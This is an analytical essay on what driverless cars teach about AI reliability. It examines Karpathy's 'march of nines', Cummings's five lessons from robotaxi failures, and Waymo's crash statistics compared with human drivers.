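# What self-driving cars teach about AI reliability: Karpathy, Cummings and the march of nines

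## Karpathy's claim that every nine of reliability takes the same work

A self-driving car uses software, cameras and other sensors to drive with no human at the wheel. Engineers have demonstrated such cars since the 1980s, and companies such as Waymo, which began as a Google project, now carry passengers in them. The decades in between are one of the longest public records of the work needed to turn a machine that usually works into one that people can depend on.

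Two people with direct experience of driverless cars have applied the cars' history to newer AI systems, namely large language models (LLMs) and AI agents. LLMs learn from text to predict what comes next, and they are the basis of today's chatbots. An AI agent is an LLM that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the US highway safety agency, drew five lessons from the cars' failures. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla, concluded that each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes the same amount of work as the one before, a rule he calls the "march of nines".

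### The interview

Karpathy is a computer scientist whom Tesla hired from OpenAI in 2017. Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025) reports that he left Tesla in 2022, returned briefly to OpenAI in 2023 and then founded Eureka Labs, an education company. He gave the rule its best-known form in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in October 2025.

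Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade. Karpathy rejected the premise because he thinks the job is "not even near done". He noted that a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, he rode around Palo Alto in a car from what is now Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close. He attributed the delay since then to a "demo-to-product gap", the distance between a system that works in a demonstration and one that people can rely on. He said the gap is widest where failure has serious consequences. He included production software, since one mistake there can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, but not "vibe coding", in which a user lets a model write the code and hardly checks it.

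Karpathy's rule is that "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demo that works 90% of the time has the first nine and still needs the second, third, fourth and fifth. He said his team at Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, but that he did not know the number.

Karpathy used this history to support his forecast that this would be the decade of agents, not "the year of agents" that others in the industry had spoken of. He used the coding agents Claude and Codex every day and admired them, but he would not yet have given them an intern's job because he thought they lacked intelligence, handled computers badly and could not retain what someone told them. When asked why this would take ten years rather than one or fifty, he said "it just feels like a decade to me", citing some 15 years of watching how predictions turned out.

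So the ten-year figure doesn't follow from the march of nines, though a rough calculation gives a similar number. Two or three nines in five years is one nine every 20 to 30 months, and at that pace a system with one nine that needs five would get there in roughly seven to ten years. This agreement is suggestive at best, since it depends on a guessed number of nines and on the speed of one team at one task. Karpathy's rule is also about work, and the calendar time depends on how much work a team can do in a year.

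The idea was already around at Tesla before Karpathy arrived. In December 2015 the company published *Correction to article* (2015) to dispute a press report that a lone programmer had built a self-driving car. Tesla granted that such a car might manage a limited demo on a known stretch of road. Getting a learning system to be 99% correct is "relatively easy", the company wrote, but the 99.9999% that driving needs is "vastly more difficult". Days later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Fortune (2015) that full autonomy was "a much easier problem than people think" and two years away.

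Musk used the phrase "march of nines" on an earnings call in January 2022, while Karpathy still worked for him, and wondered aloud whether the target was 99.999% or 99.999999%. Knowing about the problem evidently did not keep him from making a bad forecast, because on the same call he guessed that Tesla would achieve full self-driving that year, as MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2021 Earnings Call Transcript* records. In July 2026 he was still using the phrase, by then to describe what he thought was the only real limit on the growth of Tesla's robotaxi service, according to AllMind's transcript of that quarter's call.

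### What constant work per nine implies

If *f* is the share of attempts that fail, the number of nines is

*n* = −log₁₀(*f*)

A system that fails once in ten attempts has one nine, once in a hundred two, once in a thousand three. The number need not be whole: 95% success is 1.3 nines. Karpathy's claim is then that total work *W* grows in proportion to *n*:

*W* = *k* × *n*, and therefore *f* = 10^(−*W*/*k*)

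where *k* is the price of one nine. Failures fall exponentially as work accumulates. Every halving of the failure rate costs about 0.3*k*, whether it takes the system from 90% to 95% or from 99.98% to 99.99%, and no finite amount of work brings failures to zero.

If each nine of reliability takes the same work, the work needed to remove a single failure rises tenfold with each nine. Out of 1,000 attempts, the second nine removes 90 failures, the third removes nine, and the fourth removes fewer than one. Progress therefore gets steeply harder for an engineer who counts bugs, even though the work per nine stays constant, which probably explains why people so often misquote the rule.

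People who misquote Karpathy usually say that each nine takes more work than the last. Alan Zabihi (2025), in *The March of Nines*, a post on the site of a company that sells AI security software, wrote that each nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined, but a few paragraphs later he quoted Karpathy saying something different. The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The March of Nines*, at first keeps the versions separate. He reports the rule that every nine takes the same work as "workplace folklore" and notes that some technologists believe the work increases tenfold with each nine. The table compares the three versions, counting the work for the first nine as one unit. Its last column gives the evidence needed for each level of reliability.

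| Nines | Success rate | Total work, each nine costs the same | Total work, each nine costs as much as all earlier ones | Total work, each nine costs ten times the last | Failure-free trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 99% | 2 | 2 | 11 | 300 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3 | 4 | 111 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 4 | 8 | 1,111 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 5 | 16 | 11,111 | 300,000 |
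| 6 | 99.9999% | 6 | 32 | 111,111 | 3,000,000 |

Karpathy's and Zabihi's versions agree up to the second nine and differ after that, which affects forecasts. Kelly estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion so far and expects that cars with no human help at all will take at least another decade and another $25 billion. Kelly's reasoning is that the next step costs as much as everything before it. If every nine costs the same, Waymo would need another $25 billion only if it had as many nines left to gain as it has already gained. If it had six nines and needed one more, the remaining cost would be about $4 billion.

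A contributor to the investors' forum thread *The long road to autonomous vehicle safety* made a different mistake. He or she assumed that human drivers have six nines of reliability per mile and Tesla's software has four, then concluded that Tesla was 1% of the way to matching human drivers because 10,000 safe miles is 1% of a million. By Karpathy's rule, Tesla would have done two thirds of the work, because it would have four of the six nines.

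If, as Karpathy says, the demo is the first nine and every nine takes the same work, a product with five nines should take only five times as much work as the demo. That hardly fits his claim that "the demo is very easy, but the product is very hard". Tesla's 2015 statement suggests an explanation, which is that a demo runs on a route its makers chose. A system that works 90 per cent of the time on that route may fall far short of one nine on all roads, so reaching the first nine on all roads may have taken much more work than the demo did.

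### Achieving a nine and proving it

Showing that a system has a given failure rate is a separate job from achieving that rate. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%. This requires *pN* to be at least −ln(0.05), or about 3, so the tester needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7/*p* trials.

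Each further nine therefore takes ten times as much evidence, even if it takes the same amount of engineering work. Successful demos are weak evidence of reliability. One perfect ride, such as Karpathy's around Palo Alto, is compatible at this level of confidence with a car that fails on up to 95% of its rides. Ten perfect rides in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

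In July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, one of two directors who took over Karpathy's duties in 2022 (Fortune, 2022), told investors that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Tesla decides which incidents are notable, but taken at face value, the figure shows a rate below one notable incident in about 127,000 miles, or roughly five nines per mile. On the same call, Musk named 99.999999% as the ideal. If he meant it per mile, proving it would take some 300 million miles without a failure, nearly 800 times what Tesla had driven unsupervised.

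Even the weaker conclusion holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same throughout. Lorenzo Strigini (2025) stated this condition in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. He was defending Kalra and colleagues at the research institute RAND, who had applied this kind of inference to driverless cars. Tesla did not meet the condition, because its fleet spread over six cities during those miles and by July was running early builds of a new software version. After every significant update, it is unclear how many of the old miles still count.

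Fleet growth eases the problem somewhat. Musk said robotaxi miles were growing by more than 10% a week, according to AllMind's transcript. At 10% a week, mileage rises tenfold in about 24 weeks. While a fleet keeps up that pace, the evidence for each new nine also arrives at regular intervals, but few fleets can grow tenfold many times over.

### Nines per mile, per year and per task

A number of nines is only meaningful if we know what counts as an attempt. In the interview, Patel roughly estimated that human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. That is 5.6 nines per mile but less than one nine per year. On a forum for Tesla owners, the user diplomat33 pointed out that switching from miles to metres adds three nines without any change to the car.

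The number of nines depends just as much on what counts as a failure. According to Kelly's figures in The Technium, human drivers cause an injury about once in a million miles and a death about once in 100 million, so they have six nines of reliability if a failure means an injury and eight if it means a death. Karpathy did not say whether Tesla's two or three nines referred to miles, trips or moments when a driver had to take over. At least while failures are rare, the difference between two counts of nines stays the same when the unit changes, because a tenfold cut in failures per mile is also a tenfold cut per metre. The constant-work rule can therefore make sense without an agreed unit, but one is needed to say how many nines a system has or still needs.

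For AI agents, it matters most whether reliability is measured per step or per task. If a task has 100 steps that must all go right, and the steps fail independently, then 99% reliability per step gives 0.99^100, or 37%, for the task. Raising each step to 99.9% gives 90%. As a rule of thumb, each step of a 100-step task needs two more nines than the task as a whole, so an agent needs about 99.99% reliability per step to finish 99% of such tasks. Each tenfold increase in length adds another nine to what each step needs. Independence is a strong assumption. An agent will do better than these figures if it notices and repairs its mistakes, or if its errors cluster in a few tasks.

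### How far to trust the rule

Karpathy's claim is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, and he gave no yearly failure rates or engineering hours to support it. A company with good records could test it by plotting the logarithm of its failure rate against the total work done. A straight line would support Karpathy, while a line that flattened out would mean that each new nine was taking more work than the last. Nobody at Tesla has published such a plot. Musk's remarks in January 2022 suggest that later nines do take more work. He called being safer than a human "a low standard" and said that it "gets much harder" to become ten or a hundred times better. Under Karpathy's rule, each of those two steps adds one nine and should take the same work as any earlier nine.

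Later nines are likely to take more work because engineers fix common failures first, and those that remain are rarer and more varied. Collecting ten examples of a fault that appears once in 10,000 miles takes about 100,000 miles of driving; for a fault that appears once in a million miles, it takes about ten million. More varied failures also take more repairs. If ten equally frequent faults cause all the remaining failures, engineers gain a nine by fixing nine of them, but if a thousand such faults cause them, they must fix 900. According to a 2023 essay in Communications of the ACM, such edge cases "have by no means gone away" for driverless cars, since a system that has learned from examples is only as safe as the world is similar to them. Kelly adds that doing more of the same stops working at some point, and that the next nine then requires new kinds of redundancy and monitoring, or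 a different organisation.

A nine takes less work when one general improvement removes many unrelated failures together. A better vision model may fix hundreds of faults that engineers would otherwise have patched one at a time, and a better language model may do the same for every agent that runs on it. Something similar happened within weeks of the interview. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) places an "inflection point when coding agents got really good" in November 2025. He was describing how useful the agents had become and did not measure their failure rates, so his remark doesn't show how many nines they gained. But it does suggest that *k* can vary. During Karpathy's five years at Tesla, the work per nine may have stayed roughly steady because patches became harder while general advances made some of them unnecessary. In a field with a different mix of the two, a nine would take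 a different amount of work, and that amount might not stay steady.

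## Cummings's five lessons from driverless-car failures

Karpathy's rule describes how fast engineers remove failures of any kind, while Missy Cummings has spent her career studying the failures themselves. She flew for the US Navy in the 1990s and told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that during her three years on the computer-controlled F-18, an average of one person a month died, always because of problems between pilots and machines. She then earned a doctorate in systems engineering and spent two decades designing and testing unmanned vehicles. In late 2021 she became senior safety adviser at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

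Cummings published her five lessons in July 2023 in the IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In the slide deck *Deploying AI*, she offers the same five for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

### Do cars and chatbots work the same way?

Cummings's premise is that the AI in cars rests on "the same principles as ChatGPT". In her view, both guess statistically what should come next, whether a word or a steering input, without understanding the situation. Both do contain neural networks, which learn numerical weights from examples and can go wrong on inputs unlike those examples. Engineers cannot tell what either system will do by reading its code.

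LLMs and driverless cars differ in design, training and task. An LLM learns by predicting text, while a car's vision system learns largely from images that people have labelled. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for a 2025 conference, Cummings classes driverless cars as neural networks with some hand-written rules, and generative AI, which includes LLMs, as neural networks alone. The transport engineer Steven Shladover sees "fundamental differences" between the two. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations More Urgently Than We Need Smarter AI*, he argues that driving software needs explicit guardrails on top of what it has learned because it endangers everyone on the road. A car also has to act at once, whereas a person can usually check a chatbot's answer before using it.

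Cummings told Physics Today that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", because a chatbot gives different answers to the same question asked twice. Chatbots' answers vary mainly because their software picks each word partly at random, a step that object-detection networks normally don't have. Cummings attributes differences in a car's behavior on the same road at different hours to the angle of the sun, which means the car's input has changed.

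The gap is narrowing because engineers are now building language models into cars. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides a roadmap for this work. For now, the premise is strongest for unfamiliar inputs.

### Human error moves from driving to coding

Advocates of driverless cars often say that human drivers cause 94% of crashes. The figure comes from an NHTSA study of 5,470 crashes, in which investigators assigned the "critical reason" for the crash to the driver 94% of the time. Safe Home Alabama's *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* defines the critical reason as the last event in the causal chain. NHTSA warned readers not to treat it as the cause, since bad lighting or road design may have come earlier in the chain. Cummings blames the industry for ignoring this warning, but NHTSA ignored it too. Its head cited the figure while promoting autonomous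 vehicles in January 2016, according to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016), and Visual Expert quotes an NHTSA web page that based its case for automated vehicles on the figure.

Cummings thinks automation moves human error from driving to programming, where mistakes stay hidden until the wrong conditions arise. She cites a Pony.ai car that hit a sign in October 2021, a TuSimple lorry that hit a concrete barrier in April 2022, and two crashes involving robotaxis run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

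Without knowing how many miles the cars drove, we can't tell from four crashes whether the new errors are more or less frequent than the old ones. A software error is also easier to remove than a bad habit shared by millions of drivers, because one repair reaches every car. After the second Cruise crash, the company updated its whole fleet of 300 cars within two days, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). But one mistake reaches every car just as quickly. The lesson needs rewording for LLMs, because much of their behaviour comes from training data and only indirectly from anything a programmer wrote.

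### Failures that nobody predicted

Cummings's second lesson is that AI fails in ways that are hard to foresee. Her example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. Experts at first blamed drivers who followed too closely, but reports kept coming. In May 2022 NHTSA wrote to Tesla regarding 758 complaints about the Model 3 and Model Y, which have driver assistance and a human at the wheel. She sees the same unpredictability in LLMs, whose replies change if a user reorders the words of a prompt.

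NHTSA closed its Tesla investigation in June 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents and no collisions among 695,000 cars. Typically, a car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver overrode the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. Tesla issued software updates to address the problem in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaints had tended to rise with publicity, so the decline may overstate how much the updates helped. NHTSA also said that closing the investigation did not mean there was no defect.

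The same fault did injure people in driverless cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), on Cruise, lists 7,632 hard-braking events, counted whether or not the braking was appropriate. Cruise's cars contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a cyclist, pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Cruise recalled the software and showed the agency data in which hard braking was less frequent than before.

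So engineers failed to predict phantom braking but could reduce it once they had seen it. That fits Karpathy's picture better than it fits Cummings's claim, in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), that there are "no known solutions". She also wrote there that deaths and serious injuries had led NHTSA to investigate phantom braking in Teslas, but her footnote cites a different investigation, and the phantom-braking file lists no injuries.

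She also attributed half of driverless crashes in California in 2023 to possible false detections. That figure seems to be the share of crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, and some of those cars will have braked for a good reason. Her 2025 paper implies a share nearer 20%. A high share of rear-end crashes also doesn't prove a high rate of them, because a car that seldom causes crashes will be the one struck in most of the few it has. She made a separate claim in 2023 that driverless cars have twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, which researchers can now check because the cars have driven many more miles since then.

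### Estimates and judgment

The third lesson is that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgment under uncertainty. In June 2022 a Cruise car began a left turn across oncoming traffic in San Francisco, braked hard halfway through and stopped in the intersection, where a Toyota Prius hit it. People in both cars were injured. Cummings, drawing on a report by the car safety expert Michael Woon, writes that the software had expected the Prius to turn right, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. She writes that uncertainty led the Cruise car to "the worst possible decision".

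Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) states that the Prius was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns, and then went straight on. The police held the Prius driver most at fault. The Cruise car had braked to avoid a head-on collision, which the company considered the greater of two risks. The crash was the only such event in more than 123,560 driverless left turns.

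One failure in that many turns is about five nines. With a single failure, Cruise could claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below roughly one in 26,000, provided that its software had stayed much the same throughout. But these are Cruise's own counts, and they cover only this kind of event. Cruise also conceded that its next software version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

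The case is therefore clearer evidence of a bad estimate than of a lack of judgment. By Cruise's account, the software did compare the consequences of two actions, which is a large part of judgment. It went wrong because it gave too much weight to the lane and too little to the speed, and better prediction would have corrected the error.

Cummings also claimed that LLMs cannot cope with missing information or assess whether their estimates are good enough. That was too absolute, because developers can compare a model's stated confidence with its results, and researchers have since done so for agents. But overconfidence remains a serious fault. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), a report on a workshop about using large general-purpose models in autonomous systems, describes it as AI's big problem wherever safety is at stake.

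### Upkeep, and the faults it brings in

Cummings's fourth lesson is that maintaining an AI system matters as much as building it. A trained model that isn't updated makes more errors as the world changes, a problem engineers call model drift. Her example is a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. She writes that the software estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct data from the lidar, a laser range-finder.

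According to Cruise's recall report, however, the car had detected both sections of the bus. When the rear section then hid the front one, the software treated the front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. A software release ten weeks earlier had introduced the fault.

If that is right, the bus crash is a better example of faulty upkeep than of drift, since nothing about the buses had changed. Another example may be Waymo's software recall in December 2025, which it issued because its cars kept passing stopped school buses. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Cummings suggested a flawed update might be to blame, and that Waymo did not directly address the suggestion. Operators of AI agents face the same choice, because a model they never update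 becomes outdated, but each update may break something that worked.

Cummings inferred that LLMs cannot learn of anything new until it is common enough to enter their training data. This still holds for a model's weights, but it is out of date for the whole system, because an agent with a browser can read about an event on the day it happens.

### When a whole fleet stops

The fifth lesson concerns how driverless cars affect the wider system. They stop when they can't tell what is happening around them, which is usually safe for the passengers but can cause trouble for everyone else. Cruise cars drove into active fire scenes and over downed power lines, and a firefighter once had to break a car's window to get it out of the way.

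Cummings also describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection, but she has merged two events from the same night. WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) reports that nearly 60 cars lost contact with a server within 90 minutes on 28 June 2022. A handful boxed in the driver near Golden Gate Park, while as many as 20 jammed streets downtown.

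NHTSA found that none of the Cruise stoppages it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. But Cummings worried about the harm from delayed ambulances and fire engines, which crash records would not show. Waymo had similar trouble in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Some of its cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and the company suspended service overnight, according to Fortune (2025). Cummings told Physics Today that the stopped cars were waiting for their remote operators.

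This lesson exposes a gap in Karpathy's measure, because a number of nines does not show whether failures happen at the same time. Sixty cars stalling together can block a city, but they count the same as sixty cars stalling on different nights, which is only a nuisance. Companies that run their agents on the same model share this risk, because an outage or a bad update would affect all of them at once.

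### The end of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, about two months after the article appeared, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Cummings writes that the car's software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds ahead, but the car sped up.

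The crash supports her second and third lessons, since developers had not prepared the car for a person underneath it and it moved off without establishing what it had hit. It also bears on the fifth, because Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over when something went wrong. That is a sensible way to keep the road clear, but here it caused the worst of the harm. Cummings attributes the dragging to computer vision, which she says "has no memory". That cannot be true of driving software in general, because in the bus crash Cruise's program kept estimating the movement of a section of the bus it could no longer detect.

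Cruise paid the pedestrian roughly $10 million, according to Zipper, and California fined the company for a less than truthful account of the crash. Shladover notes that the state had already withdrawn Cruise's permit over incomplete and late reporting, and that the company had no chief safety officer. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. More than a hundred thousand successful left turns did not prevent the closure, because one failure was serious enough and badly reported.

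### Oversight without a ban

In 2023, Cummings concluded that companies "should not be left to police themselves". She wanted regulators to set operating limits for AI systems, issue permits based on those limits, and use better pay and scholarships to attract staff who understand the technology. She opposed a ban on autonomous vehicles and called it irresponsible to demand a ban, or even a pause, on AI. She also mocked the "Chicken Littles who claim machines have achieved the ability to outsmart humans". Her dismissal now looks wrong in at least one field, mathematics, where language models solve research problems that had defeated specialists.

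Her position on generative AI has since hardened. In her 2025 paper, Cummings called for a moratorium on generative AI in weapons and any other safety-critical system until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate (make things up). This is narrower than the general pause she had rejected. In February 2026 she again preferred rigorous testing to outright bans on AI in weapons, but called generative AI "highly unsuitable" for them.

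Much of Cummings's evidence was old when she used it. The 2025 paper relies heavily on GPT-4, a 2023 model that could complete only about 12% of planning tasks without substantial human help. She chose it because it was the newest model with many published studies of its reasoning, not counting preprints. That standard of evidence is defensible, but it meant judging a fast-moving technology by a two-year-old model. The 2026 paper still says that generative AI cannot reliably do mathematics.

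Cummings's view of driverless cars has changed less. In February 2023 she said the technology was "not even close" to ready, in George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla’s Autopilot, Mason professor Missy Cummings isn’t afraid to call out bad tech* (2023). By January 2026 Waymo had driven about 127 million miles without a human at the wheel. Cummings responds that no company operates "an actual self-driving car", because all of them depend on remote staff to help when the software is stuck.

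## What Waymo's crash record shows, and what it cannot show

Waymo offers the best check on these arguments because it publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA requires every operator to report crashes but not mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other companies do not volunteer theirs.

Waymo's latest figures, published in September 2026, cover 271 million driverless miles through June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer). The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

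### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of people driving in the same areas. Waymo starts from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also adds an allowance for unreported ones, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. This allowance raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The benchmark for serious crashes does not include this allowance.

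The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate per driver is the one to compare with a driverless fleet. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so an analyst who compares the fleet's rate with human crashes per mile makes the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

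Some of the benchmark's flaws work against Waymo. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that people crash more at night, but the mileage data behind the benchmark are annual averages. If a taxi fleet does more of its driving at night than people do, the benchmark understates how often people would crash driving the same hours. Other features favour Waymo, because the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. But old cars explain little of the gap. Waymo says its study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering more than 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for recent models.

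Empty cars complicate the record more, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the more severe crashes of driverless and human-driven cars and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human-driven cars'. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of that difference. Waymo replies that airbags go off even in empty cars, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a good answer to the charge that the cars only seem to crash less, but it doesn't settle how much safer a passenger is per trip. If half of all miles were empty, Waymo would have about 65% fewer injury crashes for each mile with a passenger, rather than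 82%.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the crash reports that all driverless-car operators filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Operators had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park, while human drivers report far less. So the researchers read the written account of each incident and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They aimed to disregard damage to expensive sensors and the company branding on the car.

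After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of them, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there was no real crash. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 to be reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 89 involved Waymo's cars, 64 of them with no human at the wheel. The table compares those 64 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

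| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

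The Austin result means very little, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

The discrepancy in San Francisco is harder to dismiss, since 25 crashes is a fair number and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Much of it comes from the choice of human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo hardly drove. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) gives a human rate of 5.86 for San Francisco County alone, and Waymo's 1.56 would be 73% lower than that. The county more closely matches where the cars drove, but Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo. The two benchmarks differ by a factor of more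 than two, so the result depends heavily on which one is used.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgments about which crashes people would report are subjective. They checked them against signs of police involvement in the files, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. That 16% is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with signs of police involvement to roughly 180, more than the 159 they counted. Their method may therefore have understated the number of reportable crashes, although they concluded that it probably overstated it. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion to the higher total would still leave it 64% below the human rate.

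The study's method is independent, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the accounts of its own crashes. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read accounts of this kind. In 26 of the crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised this in only seven. Jang attributes this to the model following the operator's framing. Human readers may be less easily led, but they were working from the same sort of text.

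### Rear-end collisions: a share and a rate

Cummings's 2023 claim that driverless cars have twice the human rate of rear-end collisions does not hold for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, and its 95% interval runs from 65% fewer to 3% more, which narrowly includes the human rate but excludes double that rate.

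The claim is close to the truth if it refers to shares of crashes. Two-vehicle crashes in which someone hit the Waymo from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes in the study, compared with an equivalent share of 11% for human drivers. Cummings seems to have compared shares in her later work too. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports her finding that nearly half of driverless crashes in California were rear-end collisions, "about twice the rate of human driver crashes".

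Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, so her claim may still have been right about other companies. Cruise had thousands of hard-braking events, and at the time of the Land Line article NHTSA was investigating Zoox, an operator of driverless cars, over sudden braking that led to rear-end crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which used mileage data from Californian regulators, found that Waymo's overall crash rate in San Francisco was below that of human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's was well above the human rate.

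To get around the lack of mileage, Jang compares how often driverless cars rear-end others with how often others rear-end them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars from all companies rear-end others only about 12 times for every 100 times they are rear-ended. That could mean they follow carefully, brake abruptly, or both. Jang argues against the braking explanation because driverless cars were no more likely than other cars to be stationary at impact, but this is weak evidence, since a car can brake hard and still be moving when it is hit.

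Waymo's record still shows the smallest gains in rear-end crashes. Its figures to June 2026 show 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Cummings was right to focus on rear-end crashes, though wrong about the rate for Waymo.

### The California crash rates

In the same study, Cummings compared crash rates in California between December 2021 and November 2023. Land Line reports about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles for Waymo, as many as 3,000 for Cruise and 4,000 for Zoox, nearly 1,400 for Uber and Lyft drivers, and 224 for the average driver. Cummings concluded that Waymo was at best "on par with rideshare drivers", whom she described as four to six times more dangerous than the average driver.

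Cummings's comparison with the average driver has a serious fault. Much of her data on driverless cars came from NHTSA's reports, which in those years included the slightest contact, while an average driver's crashes are counted only if someone reports them to the police. Kusano and colleagues warn against comparing these sources in general. Her figure for human drivers also appears to count crashes rather than vehicles. Kusano and colleagues put the national rate on ordinary streets at 410 crashed vehicles per 100 million miles, and dividing by 1.8 vehicles per crash gives 228 crashes, close to her 224.

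A rough correction reverses the result. Teoh and colleagues judged that people would report 18% of the crashes Waymo reported, which reduces Waymo's figure from 1,000 to 180. Counting vehicles rather than crashes raises the average driver's figure from 224 to about 400. Waymo would then have 55% fewer crashes than the average driver. Kusano and colleagues found the same reduction in police-reported crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles.

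The ride-hail figure is doubtful for a similar reason. Researchers at the University of Michigan recorded ride-hail drivers in San Francisco with cameras and sensors and counted about 6,500 crashes per 100 million miles, more than four times her number. Most of the difference is presumably minor contact that nobody reported.

Cummings considered the rates statistically unsound, so she did not rely heavily on them and went on to study the causes of the crashes. The rates were unsound because the crash counts for the two groups included different things. Land Line mistakenly attributes the problem to the contrast between a few million driverless miles and the three trillion that Americans drive each year. The uncertainty in such a comparison comes almost entirely from the number of crashes in the smaller group, and more than 200 is plenty.

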